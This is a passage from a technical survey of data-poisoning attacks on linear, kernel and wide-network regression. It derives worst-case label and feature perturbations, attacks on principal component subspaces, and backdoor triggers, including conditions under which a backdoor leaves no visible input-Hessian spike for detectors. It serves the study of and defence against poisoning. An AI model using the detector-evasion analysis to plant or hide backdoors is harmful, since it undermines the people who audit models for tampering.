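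For a numerical example, take 100 training examples with three features and singular values 10, 3 and 0.5. The squared gains are 0.01, 0.111 and 4. An attacker who puts a budget $M$ into the weakest direction does damage of $\tfrac12\cdot4M=2M$, which is 400 times what the same budget does in the strongest direction. Random noise of the same total size, spread over all 100 labels, does expected damage of

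$$\tfrac12\cdot\frac{M}{100}\,(0.01+0.111+4)\approx0.0206M .$$

The best attack is therefore about 97 times as damaging as the noise. The largest possible factor here is 100, which would require the other two directions to have no effect. The noise does 97% of its damage through the weakest direction, even though very little of the noise lies there.

Hu and Duan use the same measure of damage in their theorems for linear models, where the excess risk is the expected squared distance between the trained and true weights. They bound the part of this risk that comes from the attack for an existing regularisation method, their benchmark. In a special case with stationary tasks, that part of the bound is $M$ times the largest $1/s_j^2$, divided by the number of tasks. They point out that a single direction with a small eigenvalue can dominate it.

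### A ridge penalty moves the top direction

With a penalty, the gain rises with $s$ until $s=\sqrt{n\lambda}$, where it equals $1/(2\sqrt{n\lambda})$, and then falls. When $s$ is much smaller than this, the penalty limits how far the weights move, and the gain is roughly $s/(n\lambda)$. When $s$ is much larger, the penalty has little effect and the gain is still close to $1/s$. The table gives the gains for the three-direction example, first on the parameters and then on the training predictions.

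| | $s=10$ | $s=3$ | $s=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, $n\lambda=0$ | 0.100 | 0.333 | 2.000 |
| Parameters, $n\lambda=9$ | 0.092 | 0.167 | 0.054 |
| Parameters, $n\lambda=100$ | 0.050 | 0.028 | 0.005 |
| Training predictions, $n\lambda=0$ | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Training predictions, $n\lambda=9$ | 0.917 | 0.500 | 0.027 |
| Training predictions, $n\lambda=100$ | 0.500 | 0.083 | 0.002 |

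At $n\lambda=9$, the top direction for parameter error moves from the third to the second. The worst-case damage is 144 times smaller than without the penalty, and the attacker's advantage over random noise falls from 97 to 71. An attacker who did not know about the penalty and kept using the weakest direction would do only about a tenth of the damage of the best attack.

Two directions have equal gains when $n\lambda$ equals the product of their singular values. In the example, as $n\lambda$ increases, the top direction therefore changes from the third to the second at $n\lambda=1.5$, and from the second to the first at $n\lambda=30$. The attacker does best along the direction in which the data vary most only when $n\lambda>30$.

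### Errors in predictions, and test data that differ from training data

A large error in a weight may do little harm if the corresponding combination of features hardly varies. The change in the training predictions is $X\delta w$, which brings in another factor of $s_j$, so the gain becomes

$$\frac{s_j^2}{s_j^2+n\lambda}.$$

Without a penalty, the gain is 1 in all three directions, so none is worse than another. Least squares exactly reproduces any label pattern that some choice of weights can produce, so adding such a pattern of size 1 to the labels changes the predictions by 1. With a penalty, the gain increases with $s$, so the strongest data direction is always the top one.

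Whether weak directions matter therefore depends on the damage weighting. For a single linear task without a penalty, the cumulative Hessian in Hu and Duan's general result measures the error in the training predictions, and the attacker has no preferred direction. Their theorems for linear models weight all parameter errors equally, which makes the weakest direction the most vulnerable.

The error on new data lies between these cases. Let $T$ be the average of $xx^\top$ over the test inputs, which is their covariance if the features have mean zero. If the damage is half the mean squared change in the test predictions, then $P=T$ and

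$$S=T^{1/2}(X^\top X+n\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top .$$

If the test inputs vary along the same directions $q_j$ as the training inputs, with variances $\tau_j$, the gain is $\sqrt{\tau_j}\,s_j/(s_j^2+n\lambda)$. Without a penalty ($\lambda=0$), the squared gain is $\tau_j/s_j^2$, which is proportional to the ratio of test variance to training variance along $q_j$.

When the test inputs vary along other directions, an attacker facing unpenalised least squares looks for the combination of features $q$ that maximises

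$$\frac{q^\top T q}{q^\top X^\top X q}.$$

The best label change is then proportional to $Xq$, which means the attacker shifts each label in proportion to the example's value of that combination. This moves the weights along $q$. Because the weights depend linearly on the labels, this holds for zero-mean attacks of any size.

In the example, the training variances $s_j^2/n$ are 1, 0.09 and 0.0025. If the test variances are the same, all three squared gains are 0.01. If the test variance in the weakest direction is 0.01 instead of 0.0025, the squared gain there rises to 0.04. That makes it the top direction, even though its test variance is still 100 times smaller than that of the strongest direction. If the strongest direction has a test variance of 5 and the others are unchanged, it becomes the top one, with a squared gain of 0.05. Weighting all parameter errors equally amounts to testing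 on inputs that vary equally in every direction, so it favours the directions that the training data cover least.

The unpenalised model has nearly equal gains in every direction on held-out examples from the same source as the training data, but it may have one very exposed direction on a different population. Testing on those held-out examples can therefore miss the exposed direction.

### Changes to the features

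Now let the attacker change the features by a matrix $\Delta$ and leave the labels alone, again without a penalty. Let $w$ be the clean weights and $r=Xw-y$ the residuals, with the sign chosen as prediction minus label. The clean fit satisfies $X^\top r=0$. Writing the same condition for the altered features and keeping only first-order terms gives

$$X^\top X\,\delta w\approx-\big(\Delta^\top r+X^\top\Delta\,w\big).$$

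Suppose the attacker wants to push the weights along a unit vector $z$, and let $a=(X^\top X)^{-1}z$. The movement along $z$ is

$$z^\top\delta w\approx-\big\langle\Delta,\;r a^\top+(Xa)w^\top\big\rangle ,$$

where the angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. For a given total squared size, the attacker moves the weights furthest by making $\Delta$ a multiple of

$$r a^\top+(Xa)w^\top .$$

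Each term is a column multiplied by a row and has rank one, so the best small change has rank at most two, however many examples and features there are. Grcar (2010) derives the same matrix in *Nuclear Norms of Rank 2 Matrices for Spectral Condition Numbers*, but with a minus sign between the terms because he defines the residual as label minus prediction.

The second term moves each example's features along $w$, which changes the clean model's prediction for that example. To first order, this has the same effect as moving the label the opposite way. The first term moves each example along $a$ by an amount proportional to its residual. This makes the model's errors correlate with a combination of features they were previously uncorrelated with, and least squares then uses that combination to fit the errors.

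We can check the formula on the regression from the previous section, which has features 1 and 2 and labels 2 and 4. Its residuals are zero, $w=2$, and $a=1/5$, so the formula gives $(0.4,\ 0.8)$. These match the two feature coefficients found in that section, except for the sign.

The two terms are perpendicular because $X^\top r=0$, and their squared sizes add up. Pushing the weights along $q_j$ has the squared gain

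$$\frac{\|r\|^2}{s_j^4}+\frac{\|w\|^2}{s_j^2}.$$

The top singular direction of the sensitivity matrix is again the weakest data direction. If the same budget also covers label changes, the squared gain rises by $1/s_j^2$, which agrees with the joint formula in *Computing the Conditioning of the Components of a Linear Least Squares Solution* (2007).

Suppose the weights in the three-direction example have length 1 and the residuals have length 5, a typical error of 0.5 per example. The squared gains for feature changes are then 0.0125, 0.42 and 404. The residual term contributes $25/0.5^4=400$ of the 404. The best small change to the features does about 100 times as much damage as the best label change of the same size.

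Numerical analysts saw the same effect when they studied rounding errors. In 1966, Golub and Wilkinson found that the matrix $X^\top X$ affects the accuracy of least squares even when the algorithm avoids computing it. According to *Make the most of what you have* (2025), the error of a good solver should grow with the condition number of the data (the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest) when the residuals are small, and with the square of that number when they are large.

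*Solution of Least Squares Problems with Randomized Preconditioned Normal Equations* (2025) considers only changes to the feature matrix, because they tend to influence the solution much more than changes to the labels. But if the model fits the data perfectly and its weight vector has length less than 1, label changes do more damage than feature changes of the same size.

When damage is measured by the error in predictions on the clean training inputs, feature changes still have a preferred direction, although label changes do not. Multiplying the squared gain by $s_j^2$ gives $\|r\|^2/s_j^2+\|w\|^2$, so the weakest direction is still the most exposed unless the residuals are zero.

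With a ridge penalty, the formula for the best change has the same form, but $a$ becomes $(X^\top X+n\lambda I)^{-1}z$. Along the weakest direction of the example, a penalty of $n\lambda=9$ reduces the length of $a$ from 4 to 0.108. The two terms are no longer perpendicular, and they partly cancel by an amount that depends on the clean weights. In the ridge example of the previous section they cancel completely, so the features had zero gain there.

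Backdoor attacks can have a similar structure. Granziol and Flynn model one in ridge regression by adding the same trigger to a fraction of the examples and flipping their labels. Adding the trigger is a rank-one change to the features. They fix the trigger in advance and calculate how well it works, so they do not look for the worst direction.

### Budgets beyond the small-change formula

Li, Lai and Cui, in *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression*, studied attacks of finite size without relying on a first-order approximation. Their attacker wants to raise or lower one chosen coefficient. In the first version of the problem, the attacker adds a single example with features $x_0$ and label $y_0$, whose total squared size is at most $M$. With $A=(X^\top X)^{-1}$, refitting changes the weights by exactly

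$$\frac{A x_0\,(y_0-x_0^\top w)}{1+x_0^\top A x_0}.$$

The numerator multiplies the new example's features by the clean model's error on it. The denominator limits the influence of an example with extreme features, because the model adjusts to fit it.

Maximising this expression is not a convex problem, but Li and colleagues turned it into one they could solve exactly. The solution comes from a matrix with only two nonzero eigenvalues, one positive and one negative. The positive eigenvalue gives the largest possible rise in the coefficient, and the negative one the largest possible fall. For ridge regression, only the matrix $A$ changes.

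The sensitivity matrix would not capture this attack. An added example whose entries are all zero has no effect on the fit, and small changes to those entries have no first-order effect, because the numerator contains a product of two small quantities. For small budgets, the shift in the coefficient is therefore proportional to $M$, compared with $\sqrt M$ for a change to existing data. Weak directions are still the most exposed, because of $A$. Suppose the three features in the example line up with the three singular directions, and the clean weights are $(1,0,0)$. With $M=0.25$, the best added example can move the third coefficient by 0.50 and the first by 0.003.

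An attack on one coefficient usually changes the others too, so Li and colleagues also looked for the added example that changes the targeted coefficient while moving the rest as little as possible. This problem has no closed-form solution, but a sequence of convex approximations found the global optimum in their experiments, where they predicted returns on the Istanbul Stock Exchange from seven other indexes.

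Their most powerful attacker adds a rank-one matrix to the features, which can alter a single entry or delete a feature or an example. If $\sqrt M$ reaches the smallest singular value, the attacker can change the coefficient without limit, because cancelling the weakest direction removes all information about one combination of weights. In the three-direction example this takes $M=0.25$, or 0.23% of the total squared size of the features. The small-change formula doesn't predict this breakdown, because its gain is finite. A ridge penalty prevents the breakdown by keeping the weights finite.

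For smaller budgets, the objective is a ratio of two fourth-degree polynomials. Li and colleagues wrote the change as a column times a row and optimised each in turn while holding the other fixed. They solved each step exactly and proved that the procedure approaches critical points, but a critical point may not be the best attack overall. On their stock data, the procedure did better than projected gradient descent, which became unstable as the budget approached the smallest singular value.

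They also ran the attack on measurements of 1,599 red wines, aiming to raise the density coefficient in a model that predicts quality. The poisoned model fitted the altered training data well but performed extremely badly on clean test data. The attacker's changes to the training features created the mismatch between training and test data that the gain formula penalises.

Li and colleagues left open how to find the best change of any rank. For small budgets, the formula $ra^\top+(Xa)w^\top$ gives the answer. Restricting the attacker to rank-one changes weakens the attack only a little. The formula gives a matrix of rank at most two, and the larger singular value of such a matrix is at least 71% of its Frobenius norm, so the best small rank-one change moves the coefficient at least 71% as far as the best unrestricted one.

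### Dropping the weak directions

Since weak directions are so exposed, a developer might leave them out by using principal component regression, which keeps the $k$ directions along which the features vary most and fits the labels on those alone. In the example, dropping the third direction cuts the largest label gain from 2 to 0.333. An attacker who can change the features may then try to alter which directions the method keeps.

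Li, Lai and Cui (2020), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Subspace Learning*, worked out the best attack of this kind. They measured the damage by the largest angle between the subspace learned from clean data and the one learned from poisoned data. If the clean data lie entirely within a $k$-dimensional subspace, the best rank-one change turns it by

$$\theta=\arcsin\!\left(\frac{\sqrt M}{s_k}\right)$$

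as long as $\sqrt M$ is no larger than $s_k$, the smallest non-zero singular value. Larger budgets achieve 90 degrees. A change half the size of $s_k$ therefore turns the subspace by 30 degrees, and the other singular values make no difference.

Real data usually vary outside the retained subspace, and then the gap between $s_k$ and $s_{k+1}$ also matters. An attacker can reach 90 degrees by lowering $s_k$ and raising $s_{k+1}$ until they meet. Moving both by the same amount requires a change of size $\sqrt M=(s_k-s_{k+1})/\sqrt2$, while a rank-one change must have size $s_k-s_{k+1}$. If the developer keeps two directions in the example, the attacker needs a change of size 1.77, or 2.5 if it must have rank one. Full least squares breaks down at a change of size 0.5.

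Li and colleagues proved that, for budgets below this threshold, the best change involves only the last direction kept and the first one dropped. In the basis of the singular vectors, the change's non-zero entries fit into a two-by-two block, so it too has rank at most two.

The attacked model used four principal components to predict the octane rating of gasoline from light measurements at 401 wavelengths. Its fit worsened as the attack's budget grew. Under the unrestricted attack, the fit dropped sharply at the predicted threshold, where the size of the change to the data was $1/\sqrt2$ times the gap between the fourth and fifth singular values.

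### Experiments with different solvers

All these formulas assume that training finds the exact solution. Liu, Carr and Sun (2024) examined whether the choice of algorithm matters in *Empirical Perturbation Analysis of Linear System Solvers from a Data Poisoning Perspective*. They compared two attacks on the features. One maximised the error on test data that the attacker knew. The other maximised the condition number of the training features, so it used neither the labels nor the test data.

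On a small regression with six training examples and three features, Liu and colleagues concluded that the condition-number attack damaged a direct solver more than the attack on test error did. In their table, this holds only at the largest of four budgets, where the condition-number attack produced a test error of 105.9 and the attack on test error produced 74.3. At the three smaller budgets, the attack on test error did about three times as much damage as the condition-number attack. The test error from that attack fell from 99.8 to 74.3 when the budget rose from 0.5 to 1. The maximum error cannot fall as the budget grows, so the numerical search must have missed the best attack at the largest budget. The results at smaller budgets fit the theory, in which the weakest data direction is a poor guide unless it also matters for the test error.

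The team then ran six iterative solvers on a system with 20 equations and 20 unknowns. All six reached the same test error: 2.08 on clean data, 4.07 under the strongest test-error attack and 2.49 under the strongest condition-number attack. This is expected, since solvers that run to convergence all solve the same equations. They differed only in the number of steps. Gradient descent took 106 steps on clean data, 398 under the test-error attack and 910 under the condition-number attack. GMRES, a method designed for large systems, took 14 steps on clean data and at most 15 under attack.

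Stopping early does change the sensitivity. If gradient descent on half the total squared error starts from fixed weights and takes $t$ steps of size $\kappa$, its gain for label changes is

$$\frac{1-(1-\kappa s^2)^t}{s}.$$

With $\kappa=0.01$ and 50 steps, the gains in the three-direction example are 0.100, 0.330 and 0.235. The second direction is the top one, as it was under the ridge penalty with $n\lambda=9$, because 50 steps of gradient descent fit little of the weakest direction. If training continues, the third gain rises towards 2 and the weakest direction becomes the most exposed again.

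## Kernel models and wide networks

Kernel ridge regression is linear in the labels, like ordinary ridge regression, so the same analysis of label changes applies, with the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix in place of the squared singular values of the data. The analysis also applies to some wide neural networks, because they train almost like kernel models. Changes to the inputs are harder to analyse in both cases because they alter the kernel matrix.

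### Gains for label changes

Write the penalty as $n\lambda$ again, so that the model predicts

$$f(x)=k(x)^\top(K+n\lambda I)^{-1}y .$$

Let $b$ be an eigenvector of $K$ with length 1 and eigenvalue $\kappa$. If the attacker adds $b$ to the labels, the predictions on the training examples change by

$$K(K+n\lambda I)^{-1}b=\frac{\kappa}{\kappa+n\lambda}\,b .$$

This gain rises with $\kappa$, so the leading eigenvector is the top direction. Granziol adds up the same factors over all eigenvectors to measure how much of the data a kernel model can fit.

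Every entry of a Gaussian kernel matrix is positive, so all the entries of its leading eigenvector have the same sign. The attacker therefore raises or lowers all the labels together, with the largest changes where examples have many close neighbours. A pattern that varies sharply between neighbours lies along eigenvectors with small $\kappa$, so the penalty keeps the model from fitting it.

The result is different if we measure damage by the size of the change in the learned function. Kernel methods define this size as the length of the weight vector in the feature space that the kernel implies. A label change $\eta$ changes the function by an amount of size $\sqrt{\alpha^\top K\alpha}$, where $\alpha=(K+n\lambda I)^{-1}\eta$, so the gain along $b$ is

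$$\frac{\sqrt{\kappa}}{\kappa+n\lambda}.$$

Setting $\kappa=s^2$ turns both formulas into those for linear ridge regression, so this gain peaks at $\kappa=n\lambda$. The size of the change in the function matters because it limits the harm at every input. With a Gaussian kernel, no prediction can change by more than this amount.

For two training examples with similarity 0.9, the eigenvalue is 1.9 for moving both labels the same way and 0.1 for moving them in opposite ways. At $n\lambda=0.1$, moving both labels the same way has the larger gain on the training predictions (0.95 versus 0.50), but moving them in opposite ways has the larger gain in function size (1.58 versus 0.69), because the function has to bend sharply to separate two close neighbours. At $n\lambda=1$, moving both labels the same way has the larger gain on both measures. The top direction for function size changes at $n\lambda=\sqrt{1.9\cdot0.1}\approx0.44$.

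For the error on a given set of new inputs, the sensitivity matrix maps training labels to predictions on those inputs. Liu, Si and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning*, studied label propagation, which spreads a few known labels to many unlabelled examples according to their Gaussian-kernel similarity. The predictions are a fixed matrix times the known labels. They found that, under a limit on the length of the label change, the best attack is along the top right singular vector of that matrix, with either sign.

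This holds when the attacker wants to move the predictions as far as possible from their clean values. An attacker who knows the true answers can instead maximise the actual error, which adds a slope term like the one in the discussion of the sensitivity matrix. Liu and colleagues gave a gradient method for this case and proved it reaches the global optimum.

### A single test point

For one test input $x$, the prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, $a^\top y$, with weights

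$$a=(K+n\lambda I)^{-1}k(x).$$

The sensitivity matrix has one row, $a^\top$. The best label change is $\sqrt M\,a/\|a\|$, and it moves the prediction by $\sqrt M\,\|a\|$. Example $i$ gets a share $a_i^2/\|a\|^2$ of the budget.

These weights depend on more than similarity to $x$. With training examples at positions 1 and 2 on a line, the test point at 0, and a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the similarities to the test point are 0.61 and 0.14. At $n\lambda=0.1$ the weights are 0.69 and $-0.26$. The second weight is negative because the model extrapolates the trend between the two labels, so lowering the label at 2 raises the prediction at 0. To raise the prediction, the attacker therefore raises the nearer label and lowers the farther one, using 88% of the budget on the nearer. At $n\lambda=10$ both weights are positive, 0.055 and 0.009, and as the penalty grows further they approach the similarities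 divided by $n\lambda$.

The number of neighbours matters too. Suppose $m$ training examples are identical to the test point, with all kernel values equal to 1 and no other examples nearby. Each has weight $1/(n\lambda+m)$, so the gain is

$$\|a\|=\frac{\sqrt m}{n\lambda+m}.$$

With $n\lambda=10$, the gain is 0.091 for one neighbour, 0.158 for ten and 0.095 for ninety. A prediction that depends on ten neighbours is therefore more exposed than one that depends on a single neighbour, because the penalty shrinks the effect of one label more than the combined effect of ten labels shifted together. With many more neighbours, averaging makes each label matter less and the gain falls again. Without a penalty, the gain for $m$ neighbours is $1/\sqrt m$, which falls with every extra neighbour.

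*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weights to certify predictions against label flips. It also shows that in a sufficiently regularised support vector machine, every training example gets the same coefficient whatever the labels are, so only the raw similarities determine which labels matter. Very few labels can decide a prediction. In an example from *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025), relabelling two training images as the digit 4 changed the prediction for one test image to 4.

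### Changes to the inputs

Moving a training input $x_i$ changes a whole row and column of $K$, as well as one entry of $k(x)$. For small movements $\delta_i$, differentiating the prediction at $x$ gives

$$\delta f(x)\approx\sum_i\left[\frac{y_i-f(x_i)}{n\lambda}\,\nabla h(x_i)-a_i\nabla f(x_i)\right]\cdot\delta_i ,$$

$$h(u)=k(u,x)-\sum_j a_j\,k(u,x_j).$$

Here $h$ is the part of the similarity to the test point that the model cannot reproduce from the training examples. When the kernel is the ordinary inner product, the formula reduces to the one for feature changes in linear regression, and the two terms in the brackets play the same roles.

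A small-budget attack on the inputs therefore still has a top direction. However, the input formula is accurate only for small changes, while the label formula is exact for any budget. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, two inputs at distance 2 have similarity 0.135. If one of them moves a unit closer, the first-order formula gives a similarity of 0.41, but the true value is 0.61. If it moves a unit away, the formula gives $-0.14$, although this kernel is never negative, and the true value is 0.01.

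A strong penalty limits how much a change in the kernel matrix can matter. Minoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026), in *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width*, give a bound for this. If the attacker changes $K$ by at most $\epsilon$ in spectral norm, and $\epsilon<n\lambda$, then $(K+n\lambda I)^{-1}$ changes by at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{n\lambda\,(n\lambda-\epsilon)}.$$

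For $\epsilon=0.1$, the bound is 0.11 when $n\lambda=1$ and 5 when $n\lambda=0.2$.

For larger changes, finding the worst attack requires a search. Liu and colleagues could treat label changes as a quadratic problem, but they used gradient-based optimisation for feature changes. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) treats the attack as an optimisation problem with training nested inside it. For wide networks, the paper rewrites this as a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solving the program takes more computation as the number of labelled training examples grows.

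### When wide networks behave like kernel models

All the label formulas above apply to a wide network if its training amounts to kernel ridge regression with the neural tangent kernel. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (Tsilivis and Kempe, 2022) lists the usual conditions: infinite width, suitable starting weights and a small learning rate.

The equivalence also requires the penalty to act on the distance from the starting weights, and *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data* (2019) proves it for that case. Ordinary weight decay pulls the weights toward zero instead, and Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, point out that the kernel analysis does not work with it. They constructed a problem in $d$ dimensions that the best regularised network learns from a number of examples proportional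 to $d$, while the tangent kernel needs at least on the order of $d^2$.

Real networks have finite width, so the match is only approximate. For the support vector version of the result, Mohgaonkar and colleagues quote an error bound proportional to $\ln w/\sqrt w$, where $w$ is the width of the narrowest layer. Increasing $w$ from a thousand to a million reduces the bound by a factor of only about 16. Width alone does not guarantee kernel behaviour. According to *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026), the scale of the starting weights and the parametrisation can decide whether a network trains like a kernel model or learns new features. Researchers have designed some parametrisations so that even very wide networks keep learning features.

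Inside the kernel regime, the length of training matters as it did for linear models. The closed-form solution that Tsilivis and Kempe use implies that, without a penalty, a label change along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\kappa$ has a gain on the training predictions of

$$1-e^{-\rho\kappa t}$$

after training time $t$ at learning rate $\rho$. The network picks up the leading eigenvectors first, so they have the largest gains if training stops early. With unlimited training, every gain reaches 1.

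Tsilivis and Kempe also found that the features with the largest eigenvalues tend to be the most robust to small changes in test inputs. Under a ridge penalty or early stopping, these features respond most to changes in the training labels, so a feature that is robust at test time can still be easy to poison during training.

It is doubtful that transformers, the networks behind current language models, behave like their kernels. Minoza and colleagues analysed a simplified, linear form of attention, the operation transformers use to mix information from different parts of an input. This form replaces the data matrix $X$ with $XX^\top X$, which cubes the singular values and so makes weak directions much weaker relative to strong ones. They concluded that, to behave like its kernel, such a network would need a width of more than $10^{24}$ on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and more than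 $10^{29}$ on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

Those figures call for caution because the proof relies on an upper bound on the error, which can show that a certain width is enough but not that a smaller one fails. The simplified layer also mixes all the training examples with one another, whereas attention in a transformer normally mixes the parts of a single input. The measurements are more direct evidence. As width increased, an ordinary two-layer network moved steadily closer to its kernel prediction. The attention version did not do so on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 it moved further away.

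The team then perturbed the training inputs slightly and recomputed which of the most influential examples helped a prediction and which hurt it. Examples switched between helping and hurting two to nine times as often with attention as without it. An attacker who chose a direction from the clean data would have to allow for such shifts, as would a defender who used influence scores to find poisoned examples.

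### Clusters of mislabelled poisons

The attacks so far change existing labels by any amount the budget allows. Granziol instead considers a backdoor, in which the attacker adds $m$ nearly identical poisoned examples, all with the same wrong label $y$. Let $\zeta$ be their common location, $x_0$ a test input that contains the trigger, $k_\zeta=k(\zeta,\zeta)$ and $k_0=k(x_0,\zeta)$. Granziol assumes that the kernel values among the poisons all equal $k_\zeta$, and that interactions with the clean data are negligible at $x_0$.

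By symmetry, every poison gets the same coefficient, $y/(n\lambda+k_\zeta m)$. Adding up their contributions to the prediction at $x_0$ gives

$$\Delta f(x_0)=k_0\,y\,\frac{m}{n\lambda+k_\zeta m}.$$

With $n\lambda=10$ and both kernel values equal to 1, the shift is $0.09y$ for one poison, $0.5y$ for ten and $0.9y$ for ninety. The shift grows in proportion to $m$ while $m$ is much smaller than $n\lambda/k_\zeta$, then levels off at $k_0y/k_\zeta$. It follows the gain on training predictions, because a cluster of $m$ identical examples has a kernel eigenvalue of $\kappa=k_\zeta m$.

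The attack reaches half its maximum effect at $m=n\lambda/k_\zeta$ poisons, so the number needed depends on how the developer scales the penalty $\lambda$ with the dataset size $n$. If $\lambda$ stays constant as the dataset grows, the attacker must poison a fixed share of the data, but if $n\lambda$ stays constant, the same number of poisons is enough for any dataset size.

The assumption about clean data is demanding. A small trigger leaves a poisoned image close to the original, so a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels would rate it as very similar to correctly labelled images. If $c$ clean examples with label $-y$ sit at the same location as the poisons, and all kernel values are 1, the prediction there becomes

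$$y\,\frac{m-c}{n\lambda+m+c}.$$

Ten clean examples would cancel ten poisons, so the theory needs a representation in which the poisons are close to triggered test inputs but far from clean examples of their original class.

Granziol argues that trained networks produce such a representation, and measured the features just before the final layer of an image network trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison. The average features of the nine non-target classes lay 5.1 to 6.2 units from the target class's average without the trigger, and 1.1 to 1.8 units away with it. This supports the clustering assumption, but Granziol did not work out how much the remaining spread affects the formulas.

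### An effective poison with no visible spike

One way to look for a backdoor is to examine the input Hessian. For squared loss, it is

$$\nabla_x^2 L=\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top+(f-y)\,\nabla^2 f .$$

The first term has rank one, with a single nonzero eigenvalue $\|\nabla f\|^2$. Granziol calls this eigenvalue the spike. When the poisons dominate the gradient at $x_0$, its size is

$$\|\nabla f(x_0)\|^2=R_k\,(\Delta f)^2,\qquad R_k=\frac{\|\nabla_x k(x_0,\zeta)\|^2}{k(x_0,\zeta)^2}.$$

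The factor $R_k$ determines whether the spike is visible at all.

With a linear kernel, $R_k=\|\zeta\|^2/(x_0^\top\zeta)^2$, which is about 1 if the inputs have length about 1 and $x_0$ is close to $\zeta$. A linear function can only give a high value at the trigger by sloping toward it, so an effective attack always produces a gradient. A Gaussian kernel of width $\ell$, which Granziol calls the exponential kernel, has $R_k=r^2/\ell^4$, where $r$ is the distance between $x_0$ and $\zeta$. This kernel is flat at its peak, so a triggered input very close to the poisons gets nearly the full effect even though the function hardly slopes there.

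Suppose $\ell=1$ and the attack shifts the prediction by 0.9. The spike is about 0.81 for a linear kernel with $R_k=1$, but only 0.008 for the Gaussian kernel with $r=0.1$.

A detector can see the spike only if it exceeds the ordinary curvature of the clean model, $\Lambda_{\text{clean}}$. This requires roughly

$$(\Delta f)^2\gtrsim\frac{\Lambda_{\text{clean}}}{R_k}.$$

Because the attack's effect levels off, some poisons never cross this threshold. With a Gaussian kernel and labels of size 1, $\Delta f$ cannot exceed 1, so the spike cannot exceed $R_k$. If the clean curvature is 0.1 and $R_k$ is 0.01, the spike stays hidden no matter how many poisons are added. In that case, a normal-looking top eigenvector is no evidence that the model is clean.

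This limit applies to detectors that look for one outstanding direction. The spike law omits the second term of the input Hessian, which need not vanish as $x_0$ approaches $\zeta$. But a Gaussian kernel curves equally in every direction near its peak, so the poisons' contribution to this term shifts all the eigenvalues by about the same amount and does not single out the trigger. A different test might detect this shift. In a network, the input gradient also depends on how steeply the features change with the input, so two inputs with similar features can still produce a noticeable spike if the feature map is steep.

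The spike is in the input Hessian, not in the sensitivity matrix $S$, so no singular value of $S$ shrinks when the spike disappears. A flat input Hessian therefore does not show that the model resists poisoning.

### When a stronger trigger weakens the attack

Making the trigger stronger in the training data can reduce the effect of poisoning, whereas adding poisons never does in Granziol's law. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues proved this result about trigger strength in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026). In the backdoor they studied, the attacker chooses the trigger's strength $\alpha$ in training, but its strength at test time is fixed, like a sticker of a given size on a road sign.

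A simplified case shows why. Let the trigger be a single feature that is zero in all clean examples. The attacker sets it to $\alpha$ in $m$ poisoned examples with label 1, and we ignore all other features. The ridge weight on the trigger is then

$$\frac{m\alpha}{n\lambda+m\alpha^2}.$$

If the trigger has strength 1 at test time, this weight is also the shift in the prediction. The table uses $m=10$ and $n\lambda=10$.

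| Training strength $\alpha$ | Prediction on the poisoned examples | Shift at test time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

With a strong training trigger, the model fits the poisoned examples almost perfectly using a small weight, which has little effect on a test trigger of ordinary strength. The formula agrees with Granziol's law for a linear kernel, where $k_0=\alpha$ and $k_\zeta=\alpha^2$. If the attacker could make the test trigger as strong as the training trigger, the effect would keep growing toward its limit.

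Flynn and colleagues analysed a fuller model. The data come from two Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, and the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples. The attack is the one that Granziol and Flynn modelled, but they assumed that the data vary equally in all directions. For squared loss and a trigger unrelated to the difference between the class means, the model's average weight along the trigger is approximately

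$$\frac{A\alpha}{B+C\alpha^2},$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ do not depend on $\alpha$. The weight peaks at $\alpha=\sqrt{B/C}$, as in the simplified case. For logistic loss, it eventually falls at least as fast as $\log\alpha/\alpha$, up to a constant.

Accuracy on clean data rises with $\alpha$. A strong trigger lets the model fit the poisoned examples separately, whereas a weak one leaves them looking like ordinary examples with wrong labels, which pull the model away from the true difference between the classes. In the theory, the accuracy gain depends on noise from limited data, and the gain vanishes for large $\alpha$ when examples far outnumber features. For logistic regression on two CIFAR-10 classes, this noise made up about 20% of the variance in the model's output.

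The team found the same rise in clean accuracy and peak in attack success when they trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on those two classes with 5% poison. The proofs cover only linear classifiers on Gaussian data, so the network result is an observation and does not give the strength at which the peak would occur in other networks.

The most damaging trigger direction in the squared-loss theory is the one in which the clean data vary least, whatever the ridge penalty. For label changes, by contrast, a ridge penalty can move the top direction away from the weakest data direction. An attacker who changes only labels has to work through the existing variation in the features, and a weak direction offers very little of it. A trigger adds variation of its own. In the simplified case, giving the trigger feature a variance of $s^2$ in the clean data, unrelated to the labels, changes the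 weight to approximately

$$\frac{m\alpha}{ns^2+n\lambda+m\alpha^2},$$

which is largest when $s$ is smallest.

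## When the budget is not a total squared size

In Hu and Duan's analysis, the attacker puts the whole budget into one direction because both the damage and the budget are quadratic, so returns in that direction never diminish. The attack changes under other limits, such as when a reviewer may reject any single label that looks implausible or the attacker controls only a handful of examples. In such cases, the largest singular value of $S$ can be a poor measure of the danger.

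### Some changes cost more than others

Suppose some entries in the data are harder to alter than others, or an alteration there is easier to notice. The limit then takes the form $\|B\eta\|\le c$, where $B$ is an invertible matrix that sets the price of each change. Writing $\xi=B\eta$ turns the damage into

$$\tfrac12\|SB^{-1}\xi\|^2,\qquad \|\xi\|\le c .$$

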